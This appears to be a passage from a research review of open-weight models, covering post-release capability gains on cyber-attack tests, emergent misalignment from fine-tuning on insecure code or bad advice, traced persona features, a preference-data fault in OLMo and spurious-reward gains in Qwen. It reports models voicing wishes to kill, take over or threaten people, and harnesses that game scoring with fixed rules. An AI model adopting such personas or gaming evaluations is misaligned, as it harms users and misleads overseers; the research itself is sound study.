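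Thinking Machines Lab treats this comparison as necessary but not sufficient. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or how easy it is to customise, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

### Whether a few weeks of testing can cover a year of use

When developers test a model before release, they estimate the best score it can reach with their budget and the methods available at the time. That estimate still holds a year later if nobody has found a better method or spent enough more to raise the score.

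A large company can solve much of the budget problem, since few outsiders will spend more on modifying one model than OpenAI could. New methods are harder to anticipate. A year later, outsiders may have better harnesses and training procedures, and they may train the model on answers from stronger models that didn't exist when the developer ran its test.

CAISI's score of 21.4 was a fair measure of GLM-5.2 as people could download it in July, but it did not indicate that GLM-5.3 would reach 54.4 a month later with the same base model. The speed of the gain surprised even Z.ai, which had the model's full history and its own specialists.

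A worst-case study of GLM-5.2 might have given more warning. Z.ai got its gains by training the model on practice tasks, which is broadly what OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If testers have enough time and good practice tasks, such a study can probably catch the gains that known methods will produce over the next few months, but it gives much less assurance about gains over a year.

If the modified model scores five points below a dangerous level, one new training method may close the gap. A 40-point margin gives the developer better grounds for confidence. The 30-point rise between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 suggests that a margin of ten or twenty points on a test like ExploitBench would be too small.

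Publishing scores for several budgets would also help. Suppose fine-tuning for $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 brings a model to 30, 36 and 42. Each tenfold increase adds six points, so a group with $10 million might reach 54. If the scores are instead 30, 31 and 42, the gain jumps from one point to eleven, and any forecast for a larger budget deserves little trust.

### Gains from harnesses alone

Some overhang can be found without access to the weights. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, asked AI models to build harnesses for weaker models, which the builders could not train. The tasks came from four tests of reasoning about what people believe, want or know. The builder got 195 questions with answers, about 5% of the total, and could test and revise its harness. The researchers then ran the finished harness on the full set of 3,900 questions.

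The two weaker models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini-3.5-flash, were both closed. Each score in the second row is an average over the same five builders.

| Set-up | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.5-flash |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no harness | 0.488 | 0.761 |
| Harness built by another AI model or by the same one | 0.750 | 0.871 |
| Harness designed by people | 0.939 | 0.941 |

Gemini-3.5-flash scored 27 points higher than the other model without a harness, but the two were nearly equal with the human-designed harness. Someone who compared only the scores without a harness would have badly misjudged what each model could do as part of a larger system. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.619 without a harness, and GPT-5.4-mini beat that score with most of the builders' harnesses.

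However, much of the improvement came from the harness answering questions itself. More than half of the harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini contained ordinary code that solved some questions by fixed rules. This worked especially well on BigToM, a test whose questions mostly depend on whether a character saw something change. The best builder's harnesses scored 100% on it. Nearly all of Gemini-3.5-flash's average gain came from BigToM, and its scores on two of the other tests fell slightly.

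All the harnesses also forced answers into a format that the scoring program could read. Any points gained this way show an ability that the first test missed, but points gained from the fixed rules don't, because the model may not be answering the question at all.

The runs in which a model built its own harness tell us more about what it could do by itself, because no stronger model supplied the ideas. The researchers did supply a programming environment and the example questions. GPT-5.4-mini raised its own score from 0.488 to 0.681, with about three fifths of the gain coming from BigToM. Gemini-3.5-flash raised its score from 0.761 to 0.872, as much as the average builder did.

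Harnesses also take little testing to develop. The builders ran their 195 examples about five times on average, and more runs did not reliably lead to better results. Qian and colleagues used closed models throughout, so keeping weights secret does little to prevent gains of this kind.

### Keeping an ability out of the weights

If later users can bring out so much of what a model has learned, a developer could try to stop it from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data and training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They measured proxies for dangerous knowledge so that the tests themselves would not be a hazard.

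The filtered models did poorly on that material but kept their unrelated abilities. The researchers tried to put the knowledge back by training them further on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with safeguards added after pretraining. A refusal learned in post-training leaves the knowledge in the weights, where a little fine-tuning may expose it, whereas an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject.

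The models could still use the filtered-out information when somebody put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering can therefore keep knowledge out of the weights, but a system that includes the model can still have the ability. An attacker would need to find the information elsewhere but would still benefit from the model's help in using it.

Data filtering also suits some abilities better than others. A developer can remove documents about a narrow branch of biology and still train a good general assistant. But attacking software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it, and GLM-5.3 improved at both together, so removing everything that helps with attacks might produce a model that programs poorly. Thinking Machines Lab, writing nearly a year after *Deep Ignorance*, is hopeful about filtering only for dangerous capabilities that depend on specialised knowledge,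 and calls it "an active research question rather than an established solution".

Developers also have to filter before pretraining. They can't apply the method to a model that people have already downloaded.

### The gap in cyber ability

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

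The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The upper figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. The simulated networks also have no active defenders, so the results provide little evidence about attacks on well-protected organisations.

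The comparison gave each model the same number of tokens, but open models often cost less to run. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Someone with a fixed budget could therefore make nearly twice as many attempts with the open model, and the lag in months doesn't account for this.

Average progress can also hide rare successes. In the UK AISI / CAISI tests, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, but it finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who can restart freely has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs.

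AISI made no special effort at elicitation and thinks it therefore slightly underestimated the open models. That may be right for someone who tries a few better prompts, but the underestimate would be much larger for a group able to do what Z.ai did with the same base model over the following weeks.

The lag compares models at their release dates, so it doesn't measure how much an open model can improve afterwards. GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 when the American testers assessed it were both about four months behind. Downloadable models had become much more capable between those two assessments, but the gap stayed about the same because closed models had improved as well.

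## What open models have shown about the sources of emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a good test of what open access contributes, because researchers have studied it in both closed and open models, often with the same training data. The strongest early result came from a closed model. Most later work on the sources of emergent misalignment used open models, with one large exception at OpenAI.

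### The discovery in GPT-4o

In 2025 Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. When they then asked the model about other things, its answers expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world, although nothing of the kind appeared in the training data (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*).

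Two controls narrowed down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause emergent misalignment, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the prompts explained that the code was for teaching (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*). The second control is more informative, because the answers still contained insecure code and only the stated reason differed. So insecure code alone doesn't cause the misalignment. It seems to matter whether the answers look like the work of someone who would harm an unsuspecting user.

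The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein report a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's group picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions the group had fixed in advance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues add in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that published rates depend on the judge, usually another language model that scores the answers, and on the cut-off score. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

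Betley and colleagues found weaker emergent misalignment in open models than in GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein later reproduced the GPT-4o result and tried 12 open-weight models, training each on secure and insecure code with two random seeds. They asked the models to finish 240 sentences, including one about what the model would do to somebody who had betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it wrote that it would threaten the person with a gun.

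A judge model scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how far the insecure-code version scored below the secure-code version for the five models with a statistically significant gap in at least one run.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Gap, first run | Gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
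| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only the first two models showed the effect in both runs, and both are very large. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern, reporting that alignment fell in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion weights after training on insecure code.

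Open models also let Schreiber and Goldstein look for when the misalignment began during fine-tuning. After 8 of 40 training steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding task in both runs and showed no significant misalignment. Across all runs that later became misaligned, the last safe checkpoint had learned 93% of the task on average. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't get such checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they lowered its learning rate instead. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment but didn't show when it began.

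### Building small models that show the effect

A model with 671 billion weights is hard to study in a university laboratory. Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest setting in which the effect appears, and replaced insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. According to a summary by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the experiments included models as small as 0.5 billion weights, and models with as few as 14 billion could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that the effect appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

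A tiny change to the weights was enough. Turner and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small add-on to some of its weight matrices, the tables of weights that transform the activations. With the smallest add-on, of rank 1, a matrix $W$ that used to turn activations $x$ into $Wx$ now gives

$$Wx + b\,(a^\top x)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are lists of numbers that training adjusts. If $W$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million weights and the add-on contains 10,000. The part in brackets is a single number, so the add-on can only push the output along $b$, by an amount that depends on how well $x$ matches $a$.

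One add-on of this kind, applied to a single matrix, produced broad misalignment. Such a small change probably drew on something the other weights already supported, like the abilities researchers brought out by training a hundred weights or fewer.

Other results are hard to reconcile with these. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that the effect appeared abruptly between 14 and 32 billion weights in Qwen2.5, and that larger add-ons nearly eliminated it. Those experiments used insecure code, which may explain much of the difference. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code and about 42% after training on bad medical advice.

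The format of the training data matters as well as the subject. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. The code versions had a weaker effect in every case, by 52.5% on average. The test questions ask for advice and opinions, so what a model learns from data in the same form may carry over to them more easily.

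### A shared direction in the activations

Soligo and colleagues (2025) used small models like Turner's to look for the internal mechanism. They computed a steering direction by subtracting a misaligned model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned ones. Wang and colleagues report that adding this direction to an ordinary model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned.

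Directions from models trained on different data were also very similar. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. According to Li and colleagues, the similarities that Soligo's group reported were mostly above 0.8. This work is good causal evidence about the mechanism, because the researchers intervened both ways and the result carried over between models. It doesn't show which parts of the model produce the direction.

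Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for those parts in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, each trained on one of Turner's datasets. They examined attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another's. They copied each head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original one and measured how far this moved the activations along the misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five of 368 in all three versions. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance of even one such overlap would be below one in 1,000, but the three versions had the same starting weights, so their rankings were likely to be related anyway.

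They then let the fine-tuned models write freely, but replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. The last column averages the results for ten sets of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Training data | No change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
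| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

Five attention heads out of several hundred account for most of the misalignment in two of the models, but less than half in the medical one. The test covered only one small model family and nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. A student with a single graphics card could probably repeat it.

Li and colleagues dispute that the direction is general. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from models trained on medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from models trained on medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. When they tried to repair the medical-advice model, removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28%, and it isn't clear why. Models trained on similar kinds of advice seem to share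 a mechanism that differs at least partly from the one in models trained on code.

Li and colleagues propose instead that misalignment spreads to prompts the original model represents as similar to the training data. They averaged the original model's activations over the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

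That figure is somewhat inflated, because they reported the layer that worked best and averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise. But the pattern held across many layers and was almost absent before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations before fine-tuning predicted how misaligned the answers would be afterwards.

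### OpenAI's search inside GPT-4o

OpenAI could run the same kind of search on the model in which Betley's group had found the effect. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations $h$ as a sum

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, or feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training keeps nearly all the $f_i$ at zero for any given text, so researchers can often work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

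The researchers trained the autoencoder on a sample of GPT-4o's pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features. On 44 test questions, they compared each feature's average strength before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and took the 1,000 that had risen most. They then steered the model with each of these and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment while keeping the answers coherent.

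The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The increase in its strength also correctly distinguished every misaligned model in their comparison from the aligned ones. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

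Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learns many characters from its pretraining text, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes bad answers more likely, and strengthening a villain character is an immediate way to do this. That character also has views on power and murder, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

The main finding was the same in open and closed models. In both, researchers found directions that produce misalignment in a normal model, reduce it in a misaligned one, and work across several sets of training data. Neither group needed the other's model to find them, and the papers came out in the same month. OpenAI's method reveals more about what the directions represent. Its results also partly fit Li's objection, because the model trained on insecure code had a different pattern of active features from the models trained on advice, although the toxic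 persona feature was active in all of them.

The two accounts differ on whether "persona" is the right word. Li and colleagues told ordinary models to behave maliciously and repeated their distance test. The fine-tuned models showed a clear trend, with correlations averaging −0.75, while the prompted ones averaged −0.08. If fine-tuning had just switched on a general evil character, the two groups should have looked more alike. But the gap nearly disappeared in Olmo, where the prompted model had a correlation of −0.66, about the same as the fine-tuned one.

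OpenAI's access made other findings possible. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in o3-mini, a closed reasoning model, through reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers. The model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad training examples, and found that the toxic persona feature rose when only 5% were bad, while behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. So a model that shows no misalignment in tests early in fine-tuning, as DeepSeek did after eight steps, may already have changed internally.

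OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that fine-tuning also weakens some features, and that strengthening certain ones re-aligns the model. Many of the features that re-aligned it best caused little misalignment when turned down. A list of the features that become more active therefore gives only part of the mechanism.

Outsiders can't check any of this inside GPT-4o, but they can check claims about its behaviour. Wang and colleagues reported that about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model that had received 10,000 examples of good behaviour after the insecure code. The model passed the standard test but still gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions when the prompt resembled the original coding data. The researchers saw a similar result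 in DeepSeek-V3.1.

### Tracing the effect to individual training examples

In these experiments the researchers chose the dataset, so they know it caused the misalignment. Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI asked which examples in the dataset contributed most. They used datasets that OpenAI had published with its persona study, and fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. About 45% of the model's answers to the test questions were then misaligned.

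Researchers ranked the training examples with an approximate influence function, then retrained the model with a fifth of them removed. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. They trained 12 models for each condition, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But the differences are modest, since the remaining bad advice still had most of its effect whichever fifth was removed.

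A classifier that scored examples only on how harmful they looked did worse in this test, although it also found examples that mattered. Influence scores from one model partly worked on others, but each model's own scores worked best. This limits what an outsider could learn about a closed model by studying an open one. *Concept Influence* (2026) also uses retraining to test a ranking of examples, and reports that examples from the same bad dataset can differ in their effect.

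Paulo and colleagues, who repeated part of their work on Qwen and Llama models, needed the weights and the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining data. An ordinary open-weight release was enough because they had supplied the harmful data themselves. Someone trying to explain what a company's model does usually hasn't supplied the data it was trained on.

### A fault that nobody planted

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) started from a finished model, OLMo 2 7B, without knowing what they would find. What they found was emergent behaviour but not emergent misalignment, because nobody had trained the model on a narrow set of bad examples.

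Ai2 had trained the model on 378,341 preference pairs, each with an accepted and a rejected answer to the same prompt. This method, direct preference optimisation, makes the accepted kind of answer more likely. Xiao and Aranguri compared the checkpoints from before and after it. They represented each change in behaviour as the average activations over the new answer minus those over the old one, and each training pair as the average over the accepted answer minus that over the rejected one. If $v_b$ is the first difference and $v_d$ the second, the score of pair $d$ is

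$$\frac{v_b \cdot v_d}{\lVert v_b \rVert \, \lVert v_d \rVert}$$

which is the cosine similarity again. A high score means that the pair pushed the model in the direction in which its behaviour changed.

Grouping prompts and pairs by these scores revealed an unexpected fault. The model refused harmful requests, but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. The earlier checkpoint almost never did. On 120 prompts of this type, the finished model gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time. In many of the highest-scoring pairs, the request was harmful, and the accepted answer complied while the rejected one refused. Nobody had chosen those pairs by hand, because Ai2 had collected answers from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them.

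The researchers then changed the data and repeated the preference training:

| Change to the training data | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.63 |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.67 |
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 2.86 |
| Swap accepted and rejected answers in those 30,000 pairs | 1.66 |

This is the clearest tracing result, because the researchers identified both the training stage and the data responsible in a model that people use, then tested their answer by retraining. The published error margins cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. Still, removing different numbers of random pairs gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%, so chance probably can't explain a fall to 2.86%. The 30,000 pairs are about 8% of the dataset, and many of them may not contribute to the behaviour. Simply asking a language model to find pairs whose accepted answer was more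 toxic than the rejected one also worked well, and did better when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs.

Xiao and Aranguri write that they had to use OLMo because no other recent, competitive model came with the post-training data and checkpoints they needed. Ranking the preference pairs cost about $30 in computing. Any model whose developer collects preference data this way could have the same fault, but outsiders could observe it only in OLMo.

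### Retraining with different text about AI

If fine-tuning brings out characters that a model learned earlier, the text it learned them from is also a possible source. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about AI affects how it behaves when told that it is an AI. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, which differed only in the text about AI in their training data. For two of the models, they added invented articles, stories and papers about AI systems behaving badly or well, which made up about 1% of the data.

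Each test question described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. The researchers wrote the extra documents around one set of questions and held back a second set. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any post-training.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
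| Extra text about misbehaving AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new questions, while the bad examples had a small effect that didn't. Removing text about AI reduced misalignment, but the filter removed neutral and favourable text as well as alarming stories, so the result doesn't show that the alarming stories caused it.

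After post-training, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the baseline model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained on good examples 9%. Even the model trained on extra text about misbehaving AI did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that a behaviour may be easier to train away once the model has learned to recognise it.

They ran each condition only once because each run took about 20,000 chip-hours. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting badly. Most importantly, they report that the extra good examples did not protect models from emergent misalignment. So text about AI can shift a model's choices, but nobody has shown that it is a source of the effect Betley's group found.

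Outsiders could run this experiment only because others had published the checkpoint and data it used. The baseline reused a checkpoint from the *Deep Ignorance* project, the pretraining text was a public dataset, and the post-training data came from Olmo 3.

### Which findings came from open models

| Finding | Where it came first | What the researchers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code causes broad misalignment | Closed, with weaker results in open models | A fine-tuning API |
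| Bad advice causes it too | Both, at about the same time | Fine-tuning |
| Rewarding bad answers causes it too | Closed | Reinforcement learning on the model |
| A rank-1 add-on is enough | Open | Weights |
| A direction in the activations controls it | Both, at about the same time | Weights |
| Some of the directions resemble characters | Closed | Weights and pretraining text |
| It appears late in fine-tuning | Open | Fine-tuning checkpoints |
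| Some bad examples matter more than others | Open | Weights and fine-tuning data |

Open weights mattered most for checking and correcting findings. Li's objection to the shared direction, for instance, came from researchers who could download several models, train them on other data and examine their internals. Nobody outside OpenAI can test the persona account of GPT-4o in the same way. The discovery itself did not require open weights, and OpenAI would have found its persona features without them.

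### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model could learn to give bad medical advice and still behave well on everything else. That would fit the training data as well as broad misalignment does, and researchers still can't fully explain why ordinary fine-tuning so rarely produces this narrow behaviour.

Part of the reason may be that the training data don't require the damage to be narrow. In the rank-1 add-on, $a$ determines which inputs trigger the push along $b$. To keep the damage narrow, $a$ would have to respond only to medical questions. But if every training example is a medical question, an $a$ that responds to all questions achieves an equally low training loss.

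That can't be the whole explanation, because adding good answers on other subjects should then solve the problem. According to Paulo and colleagues, Kaczér and colleagues tried this and several other remedies, and found none that fully kept the narrow behaviour while preventing the broad one. Soligo and colleagues, in a second paper in 2026, obtained narrow misalignment by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. So the weights can support the narrow solution, but training needs something like this penalty to reach it. Zhang and colleagues varied the training schedule without such a penalty, and found no strong case of a better-aligned model that had learned the task equally well.

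On the persona account, this may be because strengthening one existing character is a smaller change than building a new rule about medicine. But that leaves open what in pretraining created the character. OpenAI inferred what its features represent by reading the texts that activate them. To show that certain texts created those features, researchers would have to remove the texts and retrain the model, which nobody has reported doing for emergent misalignment.

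## Whether weights are enough to find a source when the training data are secret

In 2025 researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math, an open-weight model from Alibaba, by rewarding its answers to mathematics problems at random, and it got much better at mathematics. Other groups have been trying to explain this since. They can download the model and repeat the training, but Alibaba hasn't published the pretraining text, so the case is a good test of how much outsiders can explain with the weights alone.

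### Gains from meaningless rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally go only to correct answers. They changed only the rule for giving rewards. The table shows how much the version with 7 billion weights gained on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain (percentage points) |
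|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A common answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in the required box | 13.8 |

When the researchers set the chance of a random reward to zero, the model didn't change, as the mathematics predicts. With chances of 0.1%, 30% and 70%, the model made similar gains at different speeds.

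They then tried eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed level or got worse when the reward had little to do with whether the answer was correct. The training was the same throughout, so the different results must come from how the models differed beforehand.

Shao and colleagues looked for something that only Qwen2.5-Math did, and found that about 65% of its answers contained Python code. The model couldn't run the code, so it had to work out the results itself. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with any of the spurious rewards, roughly 90% or more of its answers contained code. Scores also rose when the researchers encouraged code directly, through prompts or rewards.

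More frequent code can explain only part of the gain, though. With those accuracies, a model that uses code 65% of the time scores 49%, and one that always uses it scores 61%, a rise of 12 points at most. Random rewards added 21 points, so some of the answers must also have become more accurate.

The consistent effect of random rewards is also odd, because on average they should push the model in no particular direction. The 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* left this open, and the 2026 version attributes it to clipping, a detail of the training method.

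The method has the model write several answers to each problem. Each answer gets an advantage $A$, which is positive if its reward was above the group's average and negative if it was below. For each token, let $r$ be its probability after an update divided by its probability before. Training tries to increase

$$\min\left(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\right)$$

where clip replaces $r$ with the nearer limit if it falls outside the range. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, a positive advantage stops pushing it up, but a negative one still pushes it down. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, only the upward push still works.

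A token with a probability of 0.9 can't become 20% more likely, because its probability would exceed 1. Training therefore pushes it back up when it falls but never pushes it back down. A token with a probability of 0.02 can be pushed back in either direction, which makes it hard for that token to become common. Over many updates, random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model was already likely to do, which in this case included writing code.

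### Signs that Qwen had seen the test

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected a simpler explanation, that the test problems were in Qwen's pretraining text. They gave models the first part of each problem to complete. One problem asks how many whole numbers $n$ greater than 1 make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word, followed by a solution and the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question.

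The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly after seeing the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

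When given unfinished problems from MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math completed the text of 273 and Llama completed 19. Qwen2.5-Math also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the unfinished problems, against 2.4% for Llama. But it completed none of the 100 newer problems in LiveMathBench, and a model that was just good at guessing how competition problems end should have completed some of them. This pattern is hard to explain unless the older problems, or close copies, were in the training text. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Alibaba's technical report acknowledges possible contamination because the training and test parts of the MATH dataset are so similar.

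Wu and colleagues tested whether contamination caused the gains from random rewards by repeating the reinforcement learning on newly generated long arithmetic problems, which could not have been in any model's training data. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged it. They concluded that random rewards had mainly helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers, and that strong mathematical ability could not explain the earlier gains.

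That conclusion goes a little too far, because the new problems are also of a different kind from those in MATH-500. One of them has the answer 6490.42220471333. A habit of writing code may help a model with a competition problem but do little when it has to multiply out such an expression without running the code. New problems of the same kind as the old ones would be a better test. AIME 2025, which Shao and colleagues used, comes close, because its questions are more recent than the training data of all their models. Qwen2.5-Math's scores on it changed by between −0.4 and 4.5 points with rewards other than the correct answer, whereas random rewards had added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. This favours Wu's explanation, but each AIME set has only 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

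Some of the gain may reflect low starting scores rather than either explanation. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse with Alibaba's official chat template in the prompt than without it. Much of the apparent learning only brought Qwen2.5-Math up to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, including Shao's, after comparing their starting scores with official or standardised ones. They argue that a trained model should at least beat good prompting, which requires no training.

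### Why the dispute is still open

Later work suggests that both accounts are incomplete. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards also helped a Llama model on two types of reasoning task. Llama almost never wrote code on those tasks, so a coding habit isn't necessary for the effect.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes random-reward training on checkpoints of OLMo 2. Two starting models received the same answers and random rewards, but one changed more than the other. The researchers also trained a model on strings of random tokens, with and without an instruction to solve a maths problem, and got sharply different results. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The instruction apparently brings out useful behaviour, and random updates then reinforce some of it. This explanation doesn't depend on the test having been in the model's training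 data.

*Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, compares clipping, contamination and the strength of the starting model as explanations. Those who favour the starting model argue that the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal. The review calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies particular layers in which spurious-reward training seems to switch the model from reasoning to recalling answers. The researchers treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards. But a question the model had learned to solve would also meet that definition. So they may have found where the change happens, but their claim that the model switches to recall still depends on a guess about the training data.

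Contamination also weakens some of the evidence that reinforcement learning mostly draws out latent abilities. Yue and colleagues relied largely on Qwen2.5 models and included AIME problems, and Karan and Du used MATH-500. If a base model solves an old problem once in 256 attempts, it may be reproducing a memorized solution. Sound reasoning doesn't rule this out, since Qwen2.5-7B also produced it for the $2^{24}$ problem after seeing less than half the question. Contamination is less likely to explain Yue's result on Minerva, because the two Qwen models that Wu's group tested could complete almost none of those problems.

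### What the training text would add

The completion test shows indirectly that a problem was probably in the training text, but not how many copies there were, whether they came with solutions, or whether they came from stray web pages or a dataset that Alibaba chose. A score of zero is even less informative, because the model could have benefited from seeing a translated or reworded version without being able to recite the original.

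If outsiders had the training text, they could search it for the competition problems. Ai2's OLMoTrace already does a similar search for OLMo models. A match to an entire problem would show that the model was trained on it.

Even if a search of the training data found all 273 of the problems that Qwen2.5-Math completed, it would not show that those copies caused the gain from random-reward training. The model might have solved many of the problems anyway, and it might also have learned to use code from the pages containing them. To show a cause, researchers would have to train the model without those pages, repeat the random-reward training and see whether the gain disappeared.

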